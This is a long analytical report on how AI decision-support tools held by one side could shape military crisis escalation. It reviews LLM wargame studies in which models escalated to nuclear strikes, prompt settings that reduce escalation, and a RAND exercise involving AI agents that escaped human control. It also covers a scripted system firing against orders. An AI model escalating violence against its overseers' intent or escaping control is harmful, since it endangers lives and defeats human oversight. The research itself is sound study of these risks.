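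The human committee threatened force, launched offensive cyber operations, imposed broader sanctions and sent ships to escort merchant vessels through the strait. GPT-4 mostly recommended high-level talks and defensive measures, though late in the game it signalled that it might escalate in response to a Chinese build-up. China backed down when it faced the human committee, but when it faced GPT-4 it attacked Kinmen and Matsu, Taiwanese-held islands near the Chinese coast, to prepare for an invasion. The human committee had decided not to use force to defend those islands either, but it had looked more willing to fight.

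Of all the games here, this one comes closest to comparing a crisis without AI with one in which only one side has it. However, GPT-4 replaced the American officials instead of advising them, and each version ran only once. Americans played China. They joined some conversations during the human committee's meetings, so they may have had a better sense of its resolve than of GPT-4's.

If the result holds up, a cautious tool on one side could make the other side more aggressive. GPT-5.2's defeats in Payne's open-ended games fit this pattern, because its opponents learned that they could escalate without much risk. But opponents in Payne's games de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, so it does not follow that a headquarters needs an aggressive tool.

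### How easily the tendency changes

If the tendency to escalate depends on the instructions, it may also be easy to reduce. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) repeated the neutral version of Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried changes that an ordinary user could make. One was to lower the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each word. Another was to ask the model to write down ways to reduce the risk before it acted.

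| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Write down how to balance aims and risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Write down de-escalation strategies | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Asking for de-escalation strategies eliminated nuclear strikes, which were already rare. Every version still became more escalatory over the 14 days. By the last day, the average score was 11.1 with no changes, 6.7 at the lowest temperature and 6.5 with the request for de-escalation strategies.

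Elbaum and Panter chose a small model with little safety training because they expected it to escalate more than Rivera's models, which would make it a hard test. But its starting score of 6.37 was lower than GPT-4's 9.78 and GPT-3.5's 20.87 in the original study. The changes might reduce escalation less in a model that is more prone to escalate.

They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. That seems too optimistic, because the experiment did not measure whether the nations achieved their aims, and a nation can get a low escalation score by letting a neighbour take its territory. The experiment also gave all eight nations the calmer settings together, so it did not test what would happen if one side used the calmer settings and the other had an aggressive tool or none, the situation that went badly in the George Mason game.

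If a short instruction can cut escalation by more than half, a careless or belligerent one may increase it, as happened when League and Dawson told Red to win. Two headquarters using the same model could get very different advice if they instruct it differently.

### Training text, objectives or menus

Researchers disagree about where the tendency comes from. Jacquelyn Schneider, who worked on both Rivera's and Lamparth's studies, compared the AI in such games to Curtis LeMay, the air force general who dismissed the SIGMA games. OODA Loop's *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think* quotes her as saying that the AI seems to understand "escalation, but not de-escalation", and that nobody really knows why. She discussed the tendency again in a September 2026 podcast episode, Schneider and McSpadden (2026), *War Games and the Limits of AI for Airmen*, whose notes connect it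 with open-ended stakes.

One possible cause is the models' training data. Rivera's team suggested that scholars of international relations write more about how countries escalate than about how they stop. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, add that the classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve. They also note that governments exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. Officials express their doubts in private meetings, so those doubts do not end up in the training data.

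In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of what had happened earlier in the game, which is a clear example of a model repeating the history in its training text. But training text alone cannot explain why GPT-5.2 was so much more aggressive in some scenarios than in others, or why a single new instruction led to nuclear strikes in League and Dawson's game. None of these studies tested the effect of training text directly by training the same model on a different mixture of texts.

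League and Dawson suspect the objectives instead. Payne's scenarios pushed hard toward escalation. Several included warnings that backing down would cost the leader allies or invite further challenges, and one included the line that success "requires decisive nuclear action". His scoring also rewarded the more aggressive player. But objectives cannot fully explain the results either, since play stayed calm when GPT-5.2 faced itself in a scenario full of such warnings, but not when Claude faced Gemini. Models seem to differ in how they respond to objectives.

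The third possible explanation is the list of options given to the model. A list that includes a nuclear strike presents that option on every turn, even to a model that would never have proposed it unprompted. In Payne's list, 21 of the 30 options were forms of pressure or attack. A player free to make any move might propose a joint inquiry, a face-saving ceremony or a secret exchange of concessions.

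The four main sets of games show why it is hard to separate these explanations.

| Games | Objectives | Moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | National aims, some in conflict | List of 27 | Escalation, with occasional nuclear strikes |
| Payne | Hold territory and avoid looking weak | List of 30 | Tactical threshold crossed in 20 of 21 games |
| League and Dawson, first two versions | Set by the players | Free | Ways out of the crisis |
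| League and Dawson, third version | Red told to settle the dispute on its terms | Free | Nuclear strikes |

Nuclear strikes occurred without a menu in the third version of League and Dawson's game, so a menu is not necessary for escalation, though it might still contribute. The evidence lacks a game with a menu and no imposed objectives, and Rivera's team acknowledged that they had not sufficiently studied nations without conflicting goals. League and Dawson propose running one model through one scenario in all four combinations, with and without a menu and with and without a set objective. They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs, which is about right for a large effect, since the earlier estimate of 93 games for each arrangement comes to 372 for four.

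The escalation may also come from the umpire. Matlin (2026), in *Position*, calls this "escalation-through-adjudication" and warns that when language models both play and umpire a game, their wording determines what happens in it. If the umpire describes a minor naval collision as an outrage, the players will respond to an outrage. Rivera's games were open to this problem because a language model described the consequences of each day's actions. In Payne's games a formula decided who gained territory, but the formula favoured the side that escalated.

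The evidence for objectives is currently the strongest of the three, because League and Dawson changed the objective while leaving the players free to make any move. But it comes from a handful of runs with unnamed models.

### From playing to advising

Panda and Reddie think games between AI models should not be treated as wargames, because a wargame is meant to study human judgement under pressure and a game without people provides information only about the models. League and Dawson reply that AI will increasingly take part in real decisions, so its behaviour is worth studying for its own sake. Both points are useful for the question of one-sided advice, since the games can reveal a model's tendencies but leave out the commander who receives the advice.

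AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* makes a related objection to Payne's study, arguing that governments have good reasons not to let a language model decide on nuclear war and that the more realistic danger is that AI will influence the people who do. Payne agrees that nobody is proposing to hand over the decision. He studies the models' reasoning partly because governments are beginning to use AI for analysis and advice.

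A planning tool would often be given a goal to achieve, which is the condition that produced nuclear strikes in League and Dawson's game. Officers usually say what a plan should achieve when they ask for one, and the military wanted Thunderforge to compare courses of action for carrying out a mission. A tool that scores plans by their chance of achieving the mission may rank a compromise low because it achieves only part of the mission. But human planners receive the same orders, and League and Dawson's game had no human players, so it cannot show whether a model would respond worse than a human staff.

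The most important comparison is between the advice a commander gets with the tool and the advice the staff would have given without it. Only the Lamparth and George Mason studies compared models with people in the same crisis. The Lamparth study had mixed results, and in the George Mason study the people were more aggressive than the models. Both used models that are now old. Payne tested more recent models, but newer versions have since replaced them, as he expected, and he thought these might behave differently.

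Even a model with no lean towards escalation could change what one side does by suggesting options that its staff had missed. In the George Mason game, GPT-4 recommended plans for evacuation and humanitarian aid, and a campaign to win public support at home and abroad, none of which the human committee had considered. Committee members said afterwards that they would often have adopted such ideas if an AI assistant had suggested them during the game. Their comments do not show how readily commanders would accept more dangerous suggestions.

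## How the side without the tool reads the side that has it

An opponent never sees the advice a commander receives. In the example of the strait, the neighbour's admiral sees only warships arriving to escort merchant vessels, and he has to work out why. The other government may have wanted a show of force, or its software may have ranked escorts as the top option and a busy commander approved it. If the admiral wants to calm things down by sending his two fuel tankers home, he also has to guess whether anyone on the other side will notice.

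What escorts reveal about a government's intentions depends partly on whether software suggested them. Suppose an official on the side without the tool initially sees a 10% chance that the other government plans to attack. A government planning an attack would send escorts 80% of the time, and one that only wanted to protect its shipping would send them 20% of the time. When the escorts appear, the chance that it plans to attack rises to 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. The official should be less alarmed if he knows that the software tends to recommend escorts, because a peaceful government would then often send them too, and more alarmed if he knows that it advised against them, because somebody probably overruled it.

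| What the admiral believes about the software | How often a peaceful government sends escorts | Chance of an attack once escorts appear |
|---|---|---|
| It makes no difference | 20% | 31% |
| It favours escorts | 50% | 15% |
| It advises against escorts | 5% | 64% |

In the earlier crisis-stability example, a new capability lowered the tipping point for striking first from one half to one fifth. At one fifth, the admiral's government would wait if it thought the software favoured escorts and would strike in the other two cases, although the ships are the same in all three. It has to guess which case it faces because it has no similar software to run the crisis through and see whether escorts come first.

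The other side might not notice if the neighbour recalls its tankers. Suppose the recall loses the neighbour 5 points, because its fleet will have to leave sooner, but gains it 20 if the other side notices and calls off the escorts. The recall is then worthwhile only if the chance of that response is above 25%. People miss such signals even without software, as American officials did with China's in 1950. A program that condenses thousands of reports could leave the tankers out, or list their departure as routine. Rautenbach (2025), in *Play to prevent*, a commentary for the European Leadership Network, mentions warnings that autonomous systems may miss signs of de-escalation. But software that tracks every ship might also flag two tankers that a tired officer would overlook. The neighbour's decision depends on which of these it expects.

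*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, a RAND study by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues (2020), observed that deterrence used to be largely a matter of people trying to understand other people. Machines add further kinds of understanding that can fail. When both sides have decision-support AI, each side's software also has to interpret moves that the other's software helped to choose. That problem disappears if only one side has it, but the people on the other side have to interpret a mixture of human and machine judgement without having used such a tool themselves.

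### Jervis and the security dilemma

The political scientist Robert Jervis wrote the classic account of how governments misread each other, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). He argued that leaders tend to see another government's behaviour as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. They know about the muddle and quarrels within their own government but see only the results of those in the other. They also tend to interpret new information to fit what they already believe, and to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious to everyone.

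A reputation for excellent technology could make the first of these errors worse, because victims are less likely to believe a strike was an accident if they think the attacker's software is very good. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government blamed outdated maps. The Chinese government rejected the explanation, and many people in China could not believe that such an advanced military had made such a basic mistake. No AI was involved in that strike, but the strike on the school in Minab apparently also began with an outdated map, even though the attacker had Maven.

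Suspicion is sometimes justified. Jervis contrasted two models of how threats work. In the spiral model, both governments mainly want to be safe, and each threat frightens the other side into making a stronger one. In the deterrence model, one government is looking for weakness, and concessions encourage it to demand more. The remedy for one situation makes the other worse, so a government has to judge which it is in. In the George Mason game about Taiwan, the team playing China seems to have taken GPT-4's caution as an opportunity, which fits the deterrence model.

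The spiral arises from the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make its rival less secure, and the rival responds with protective steps of its own. In a 1978 article, Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and nobody can distinguish preparations for one from preparations for the other. Planning software fits the second condition. An analyst can tell a minefield from a landing ship in satellite images, but the same program can plan how to defend a strait or how to seize it, and its servers look the same in either case.

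In an ordinary arms race, the rival can buy the same weapon, but a government that cannot get a comparable tool in time has to protect itself in other ways, perhaps by scattering its ships, raising its readiness or jamming the sensors that feed the software. The side with the tool may see any of these as preparation for war. If both sides had tools, each might worry less about being outplanned, but neither could see the other's plans. These points are inferences from Jervis's theory, which was about weapons and armies.

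### The CSIS experiment

CSIS tested part of this reasoning in early 2023 in two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security. According to CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, the players acted as Green State, which had a defence treaty with a small country, Orange State. Orange had a maritime dispute with Green's rival, Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons that could survive a first strike. CSIS invented the countries so that the players would rely less on their opinions of real ones.

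Purple followed a script and escalated in every round whatever the players did, but the players did not know this. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups and gave both the same briefing on the crisis, the military balance and Green's aims. Only the intelligence estimate of Purple's AI differed. One group knew how far Purple had built AI into its national security institutions, and that the two rivals were roughly level. The other knew that Purple had AI, but not how much or how it affected Purple's decisions.

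In the first round, a crisis broke out between Orange and Purple, and each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures, graded from 1 (mildest) to 6 (most escalatory). In the second round, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange. The attack killed as many as 20 of Orange's personnel and four military advisers from Green. Players then recommended a military response and said which part of Purple's command network it should affect. In the third round, Purple launched conventional attacks on Orange and Green. It hit Green's early-warning radars, intelligence satellites and bomber airfields, and threatened to use nuclear weapons if Green struck back.

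| Measure | Purple's AI known | Purple's AI unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1, mildest responses (level 1) | 10 choices | 4 choices |
| Round 1, mid-level responses (level 3) | 14 choices (36%) | 23 choices (60%) |
| Preferred target in Purple's network | Data processing and decision-making | Weapons |
| Round 3, military response | Limited strikes | Stronger conventional strikes |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. CSIS found no significant difference in the mix of measures, the overall strength of the first-round responses, the choice of targets or the players' estimates of nuclear risk in either of the later rounds. Since the average strength in the first round was about the same, the players who knew Purple's capability probably chose more of both the strongest and the mildest responses, and not knowing seems to have pushed the others toward the middle of the scale.

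The players' discussions help explain why. Those who knew Purple's AI capabilities thought the AI would detect a faint signal, so they felt able to send one while they looked for a way out of the crisis. Their expectation was the opposite of the fear that software will overlook conciliatory gestures. The game could not show whether they were right, because Purple's script did not change in response to their signals. Players without this knowledge used mid-level measures to test Purple's capabilities and resolve. They also used diplomacy more, hoping to bypass the software and talk to the people.

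Both groups wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and other sensors to the region, and both worried that Purple's automated warning systems might misread this. The first group reasoned that software trained on past events would classify extra surveillance as routine, because states often increase it and seldom go to war. This reasoning is plausible for a program that estimates probabilities from historical records, but it is less reassuring for a planning tool that uses a language model to simulate the opponent, since the models in Rivera's games escalated even without provocation.

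In the second group, some players expected Purple to see the new sensors as a threat and send forces of its own, but decided that the information was worth the risk. CSIS concludes that the security dilemma did not emerge in its game, because uncertainty about AI did not make the players' early responses more severe and the players looked for diplomatic ways out. But the reasoning of those who accepted the risk closely matches Jervis's description of the dilemma, since they took a protective step that they expected to alarm the other side. The game also could not produce a spiral, which requires each side to react to the other, because Purple's moves were fixed in advance.

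Players who knew Purple's capability wanted to slow its decisions to give people on both sides time to think. They were wary of bombing data centres, which often share sites with power and telecommunications, so they discussed ways to confuse the software that advised Purple's leaders. The other group preferred to destroy weapons, because nobody knew how much damaging Purple's software would achieve, whereas a destroyed missile launcher could not fire back however good the software was. They also thought that a quick, visible strike on a limited set of targets would show resolve without much risk of escalation. Some feared that cutting Purple's communications would make bad algorithms worse by leaving them with old information.

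In the third round, all the players agreed that Green and Purple were at war. The players who knew Purple's capability chose limited strikes and talked about signalling to Purple's leaders and its algorithms at the same time. The others argued for "escalating to de-escalate", meaning a conventional strike heavy enough to make Purple stop. They hoped greater force would make up for what they did not know about Purple's capability.

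The game is too small to settle much. Even if uncertainty about a rival's AI doubled the share of players who favour a strong response, from 30% to 60%, an experiment with only 14 or 15 players in each group would miss the effect more than half the time. The lack of significant differences is therefore weak evidence that the groups were alike. The one significant result could also be due to chance, since a study that makes six independent comparisons has about a one in four probability of finding at least one significant difference when there is no real effect. The players also discussed the crisis with their group, so one persuasive person could have changed several votes.

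CSIS acknowledges that it needs more versions of the game and more players, including more from outside the United States. No group faced a rival with no AI or with more AI than Green. Green had AI too, so the game tests what happens when both sides have AI and one is unsure about the other's. A government without AI might be even less certain about what its rival's software can do, which would strengthen the effect. Or it might know very well that it was behind and behave more like the first group.

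If the result does carry over, the side with the tool has a reason to be less secretive. Admiral Cooper publicly praised AI tools without naming them, so Iran had to guess, much as the second group did.

The side without the tool can overestimate or underestimate it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, distinguishes periods of hype, when people think a technology works better than it does, from later "trust gaps", when it works better than they think. He is describing how armed forces see their own systems, but rivals can make the same mistakes, and not necessarily at the same time. During a period of hype, a government without the tool may prepare for an attack aided by one that barely works. It may also dismiss claims about a good tool as propaganda during a trust gap, and stay in a confrontation too long.

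### Games in which one team had the software

In 2005, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran wargames in which only one side could have a program for predicting the enemy, called RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making). *Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) describes how it worked. One part inferred the mood and aims of enemy units from what they did. Another searched through possible moves and countermoves to predict where the units would go over the next 30 minutes and suggest a response. A third looked for feints.

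The games were simulated infantry battles in a city, each lasting about two hours. Blue had 18 four-person teams and five armoured vehicles. Red had 20 three-person teams of insurgents, controlled by five experienced players who never had a decision-support tool. The same Blue commander fought each battle twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with four human assistants, two specialising in intelligence and two in operations.

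Blue scored higher with RAID than with its human staff in 11 of the 18 pairs of battles. If the two had been equally good, RAID would have done at least that well by chance about 24% of the time. In the nine pairs of the second experiment, Blue's average score was 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff. Ownby and Kott call the evidence statistically significant, but the level they give for these scores is 81%, well below the customary 95%. RAID had a clearer advantage in predicting where enemy teams would go, with about half the staff's average error. It detected four of Red's nine feints, and the staff detected three.

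The most useful evidence on how an opponent reads a side with AI comes from interviews after the games, in which the Red players could not tell whether they had fought a commander with software or one with a human staff. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, report the same result for games in which each side began with information on only about a fifth to a quarter of the enemy's forces. If experienced players could not tell the difference after two hours of close combat, the admiral in the strait is unlikely to learn much about the other side's software from a few escorts.

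That result is limited because the Red players were trying to win rather than judge whether the enemy wanted war, and they were already fighting when the game began. The scores rewarded progress towards the objective, enemy deaths and avoiding friendly and civilian losses, so they did not measure escalation. The games also compared the software with a good staff rather than with no assistance, because Blue had competent help in both versions. In the first experiments, commanders had to follow RAID's general recommendations, so those experiments could not show how often officers would reject them if given the choice.

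A program that searches for feints, as RAID does, may also flag a sincere conciliatory signal, such as a withdrawal. Kott and Milks warn that an enemy who hides true information and exposes false information can lead such a program into errors that the enemy can partly predict, so the side with the tool has good reason to look for deception. But if the admiral's tankers leave, the software at headquarters could report that they are bait, and the staff could not easily prove otherwise. A human intelligence officer might have the same suspicion, so the problem is not unique to AI, and it would matter on both sides if both had the software.

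Breaking Defense (2026) reported that a newer US Air Force wargame also compared AI tools with human planners, giving both the same briefing. Six companies supplied the tools. The organisers used unclassified substitutes for real command networks because clearing new software for the classified ones might have taken months. The experiment helps in judging the quality of AI planning, but it does not show how an enemy would interpret the resulting plans.

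Christopher Whyte, a national security researcher at Virginia Commonwealth University's Wilder School, studied the people who have the AI. In two large simulations, military and policy professionals had no AI, AI as decision support, or AI with the authority to make decisions. According to the school, participants hesitated, felt more uncertain and asked for more intelligence when AI was in charge. When AI was only a tactical aid, they behaved much as people usually do in a crisis. Whyte (2025) found a similar reluctance to be assertive in an experiment with American national security decision-makers.

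If decision support hardly changes how its users behave, an opponent has little reason to interpret their moves differently. But the evidence comes from first encounters with an unfamiliar system, and a headquarters that had relied on a tool for years might act differently. The opponent may also not know whether the rival's AI advises or decides, and Whyte's results suggest this distinction matters a great deal.

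No experiment has yet tested whether giving one team in a crisis a planning tool makes the other team more likely to escalate. Rautenbach proposes the right kind of study, a simplified wargame that researchers can repeat dozens or hundreds of times, varying only whether decision support is present. Researchers would have to tell only some of the opposing teams about the tool to separate its effect from the effect of knowing about it.

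### When an AI makes the mistake

A pair of survey experiments suggests that a government accused of aggression could see its excuse backfire if it blames its software. The government might hope to calm the other side this way, since there is less to punish if no leader intended the act.

Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Algorithms and Influence Artificial Intelligence and Crisis Decision-Making*, presented American national security experts with hypothetical crises. In one experiment, the experts were less likely to take military action when AI, rather than people, had analysed the intelligence. In the other, a rival's weapon accidentally killed American troops, and the experts thought retaliation was more warranted when the weapon used AI than when only human operators were involved.

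The two results suggest opposite effects on escalation in a crisis where only one side has AI. The equipped side's leaders may be slower to escalate because they do not fully trust the AI's analysis, but the unequipped side may be less forgiving if the equipped side makes a mistake. Neither effect would arise if neither side had AI. If both sides had it, both effects could occur on each side, and it is not clear which would be stronger.

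Neither experiment studied a planning tool that only one side has. In the first, experts judged AI that analyses intelligence, which is close to what such a tool does, but the AI belonged to their own side. The second concerned a rival's AI, but it was part of a weapon. An attack that an officer chose from a software-generated list is not an accident in the same sense, because a person approved it. The other side could reasonably hold both the officer and the software responsible, or dismiss any mention of the software as an excuse. The respondents were also answering a survey, while real leaders would face the consequences of retaliating.

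Who intended an act affects the kind of response as well as its severity. In a RAND exercise, participants advised the US president on a global cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. *Infinite Potential* reports that they favoured very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself. The admiral in the strait has an easier problem because he knows which country the escorts belong to, but he would still respond differently to a deliberate threat than to the result of a bad recommendation. He has less time and less information than investigators usually need to tell them apart.

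### Chinese views

In a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese leaders would have to assume that the American headquarters had planning tools they could not inspect. In a December 2021 position paper on military AI, the Chinese government urged major powers not to seek absolute military advantage through the technology. It warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation, weaken trust between states and escalate conflicts.

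The paper describes roughly the danger Jervis would have predicted, in which one country's search for an advantage frightens the others. But it is a diplomatic document, and a government that feared falling behind would have good reason to ask its rivals for restraint whether or not it expected AI to cause a war. The government behind the paper has also made "intelligentization" an aim of its own military modernisation. Both positions are consistent with a security dilemma, in which each side would prefer that everyone show restraint but does not want to be the only one that does.

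In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Horowitz sees this as a sign that the two countries share an interest in avoiding inadvertent war. The agreement gives each government some reassurance that a nuclear order from the other would come from a person. It helps less with interpreting non-nuclear actions. A U.S. president might personally order warships into the Taiwan Strait because a program predicted that China would not respond, and Beijing would have no way to check.

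Official statements also reveal little about how Chinese officers would interpret a particular American move. China's reaction to the bombing of its Belgrade embassy is an old example and concerned an attack that had already happened. But it suggests that Chinese leaders might not believe an American claim of machine error, especially if American officials had been praising the system for months.

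## Time pressure and unintended escalation

Misreadings do less harm when there is time to correct them. If the escorts are three days away, the neighbour's government can ask what they are for, wait for an answer and compare it with what the ships do, but at three hours the admiral has to act on his first guess. A planning tool on the other side could shorten the time he has, but how much depends on which part of the work it speeds up.

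### Analysis, decision and action

Speed of analysis is how quickly a staff turns reports into a picture of the situation and a list of options. Speed of decision is how quickly someone with authority chooses an option. Speed of action is how quickly the order takes effect, for instance how soon a ship arrives or a missile lands.

Suppose that in the strait example, headquarters needs 14 hours for analysis and 4 for a decision, and its warships need 6 hours to sail. Escorts then arrive 24 hours after the first report. A tool that cuts the analysis to 2 hours halves the total to 12, even though the decision and the voyage take as long as before. If the ships were six days away, the same tool would cut the total time by only about 7%.

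Faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide. Ariga (2026), in *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance*, describes how a warning of a missile launch over the Korean peninsula would pass through sensors, automated processing and data links before it reached a person. Each stage speeds up the warning but also gives an attacker another place to interfere. The missile's flight time doesn't change, so leaders who are warned sooner have longer to think. Governments can also decide and act faster without software, by letting officers act without asking permission and by moving ships closer beforehand.

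The faster one side acts, the less time the other has to decide. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a 2026 news article, the nuclear policy scholar Stephen Herzog imagines the United States trying to destroy a Chinese target with a long-range missile that carries a conventional warhead. The launch fails, and an AI battle-management system reassigns the strike to a submarine just off the Chinese coast. That is a sensible military choice, but because the new launcher is closer, China would have seconds instead of minutes to judge whether it was under nuclear attack. A planning tool would probably make the same choice unless someone had set it to take the enemy's decision time into account.

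The most alarming forecasts depend on all three kinds of speed increasing together. CNAS (2021) reports that Chinese scholars describe a battlefield "singularity", and some Americans describe "hyperwar", in which combat moves too fast for people to control. Governments might then be unable to manage escalation or end the war. Decision-support AI leaves the decision to people, so it cannot produce such a war by itself.

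### A reply that arrives six revisions late

Suppose a decision-support tool lets one state's military headquarters revise its plan every two hours, while a neighbouring state without such a tool needs twelve hours to gather its ministers, consult an ally and agree on an answer.

| Time | Side with the tool | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 06:00 | Orders escorts into the strait | Starts to discuss the escorts |
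| 08:00 | Adds patrol aircraft | Still in discussion |
| 10:00 | Halves the number of escorts | Still in discussion |
| 12:00 | Moves the escorts away from the fleet | Still in discussion |
| 14:00 | Recalls the aircraft | Still in discussion |
| 16:00 | Orders the escorts home | Still in discussion |
| 18:00 | Offers talks | Threatens to fire on the escorts |

The neighbour's threat is a reply to the 06:00 order, which headquarters has since revised six times. Headquarters may mistake the threat for a rejection of the talks. If the plan had instead grown more aggressive through the day, headquarters might have mistaken a mild protest at 18:00 for acceptance of everything up to that point. An officer who knew how slowly the neighbour decides could avoid both mistakes.

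If both sides needed twelve hours, or both needed two, each reply would be only one revision old. By the calculation used earlier to compare the four cases, the imbalance itself adds five revisions of delay. This figure measures confusion, not the probability of war. However, two equally fast sides would have less time to notice a mistake before the next move, because they could exchange 24 replies in two days, while slower governments would exchange four.

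The example exaggerates what a tool can do alone. A staff can redraft a plan every two hours, but a commander who redirected ships that often would soon exhaust the crews, and someone has to approve each change. If a tool speeds up only the analysis, the staff might produce six drafts for each order the commander issues.

A wargame without any AI shows how a difference in tempo can arise. Long Term Strategy Group's *Regional Net Assessment* (2014), a study under a Pentagon contract, describes a one-day game covering about three weeks of an imagined war in 2020. China seized two Japanese islands overnight and immediately began follow-up operations it had planned in advance. The United States and Japan meanwhile bargained with each other. Japan's players wanted to draw Washington into the fighting, while the American players insisted that Japan should lose the first ship. China reinforced the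 islands so quickly that the allies felt they had to strike before they had gathered the forces they wanted.

China's players tried to slow the allies down further by sending ships to start a second crisis with the Philippines and special forces to stage an attack on South Korean territory that would look like Japan's work. A planning tool would have helped the allies less than one might expect, because each had already worked out that speed was essential and they were held up by a disagreement about who should fight first.

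Later in the game, politics began to outweigh strategy. Japan fired at a Chinese aircraft carrier mainly because it needed a victory after its humiliation over the islands. China had carefully avoided American targets but did not realise that one of its attacks on Japan was enough to bring the United States in. American forces then struck the Chinese mainland, which China had set as its threshold for escalating.

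### How the slower side might keep up

The neighbour could let its captains open fire without asking the capital, which would cut its response time from twelve hours to minutes. But more people could then start a war by mistake. If each of the fleet's twelve captains has a one in a thousand chance of wrongly opening fire on any given day, the chance that at least one does so within a month is about 30%. Delegation mainly risks accidental escalation, such as a captain mistaking an airliner for a bomber and launching an attack that nobody in the capital wanted.

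*How AI could make wars go nuclear* describes a near miss from the Cuban missile crisis. The captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 nearly fired a nuclear torpedo while American forces were dropping depth charges near the submarine. He could not reach Moscow, and no one on board could have explained the situation to him.

Leaders may be warier of delegating to software than to officers. In a game at Stanford's Hoover Institution, Washington staffers and China specialists played Chinese military leaders in a crisis over Taiwan. They had an AI system that could coordinate their ships' defences and had reached 95% accuracy in tests. Every group insisted that a person give the final order to fire, however dangerous the crisis became. In the game's script, the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship despite this. A side that has fallen behind might be less careful. Horowitz expects nuclear-armed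 states to take more dangerous risks with AI when they are less sure they could retaliate after an attack. By that reasoning, a government with a vulnerable arsenal might delegate more to a poor AI tool than a secure government would to a good one.

Raising the alert early gives a slow government a head start, but it can cause inadvertent escalation. In the Long Term Strategy Group's game, China moved long-range nuclear missiles out of their bases to keep them safe. The American players learned of the movement, took it as a show of resolve and sent their own missile submarines to sea. China later moved missile submarines, this time as a signal, but the American players received no intelligence about it. A faster side can wait longer before raising its alert, so it may not understand why a slower side has raised its own so early.

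A government that cannot investigate in time may also tell its forces to assume the worst. If only one suspicious approach in fifty is a real attack, that rule is wrong the other 49 times, but it may still appeal to a captain who thinks the real attack would sink his ship. Retaliating for an attack that never happened, as the United States did in the Gulf of Tonkin in 1964, is deliberate escalation based on a mistake. If the fear is strong enough, it can lead a government to strike first.

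### RAND's game of thinking machines

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* describes a wargame set in a future in which China dominated East Asia and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance its power. Its lead author, Yuna Wong, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed could lead to escalation at machine speed. Every country in the game had AI and autonomous weapons, so it provides evidence about an arms race in such systems, and applying that evidence to a tool that only one side has is an inference.

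In December 2020, the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese policy institute, published an account of the game's moves. After China declared that it would impose its will on the region, the United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI decision-support system. This was the closest the game came to taking an AI tool away from one side. The attack achieved little because the carrier was not modern enough for the loss to matter much. China then only watched as the United States and Japan held exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences set to full autonomy.

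On its AI's instructions, China next sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed. China then turned to unrestricted submarine warfare and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship. When the allies began to hunt the submarines, China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and the allies sank a Chinese submarine with its crew, causing the first deaths. China responded with a full-scale missile attack on the allied fleets, which withdrew with some damage and casualties, and China declared victory. If play had continued, the American side would have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

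RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and Wong said that the machines had escalated in ways people did not expect and could not manage. Neither RAND's summary nor her interview connects this with a particular move. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, the turning points look more like misunderstandings than effects of speed. The Americans did not know what the one-ship blockade meant, and China seems to have thought that sinking a ship without a crew carried little risk. More time might have helped with the first problem, if the Americans had used it to ask. It would have helped less with the second, because China was wrong about how much the allies would tolerate.

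In the game run by Wong's team, uncrewed targets made it easier for players to start shooting, and the shooting continued until people died, although the team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring much. Players also changed how much autonomy they gave their weapons to show resolve. A government that uses the level of autonomy as a signal may therefore choose a faster, less supervised response when a mistake would do the most harm.

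RAND's researchers also judged that escalation is less likely, and miscalculation less harmful, when people make most of the decisions and machines make up most of the forces at the front. People can stop to reconsider, and losing a drone creates less pressure for revenge than losing a crew. The opposite arrangement, in which machines decide and people are in the line of fire, is the most dangerous. In the game, the United States and Japan were close to the safer arrangement, and China was close to the more dangerous one.

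The safer mixture had a drawback, because the allies mostly reacted while China chose when to escalate. But the two sides also had different aims, and China was trying to change the situation, so the game does not show how much of this came from the mixture and how much from the strategy. The reasoning is still useful for thinking about a planning tool. If officers at a headquarters approve the tool's top option without much thought, people are making the decisions only formally. If the headquarters sends crewed warships into the strait on that basis, it has moved towards RAND's most dangerous mixture, even if it has bought no autonomous weapons.

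### The USS Vincennes

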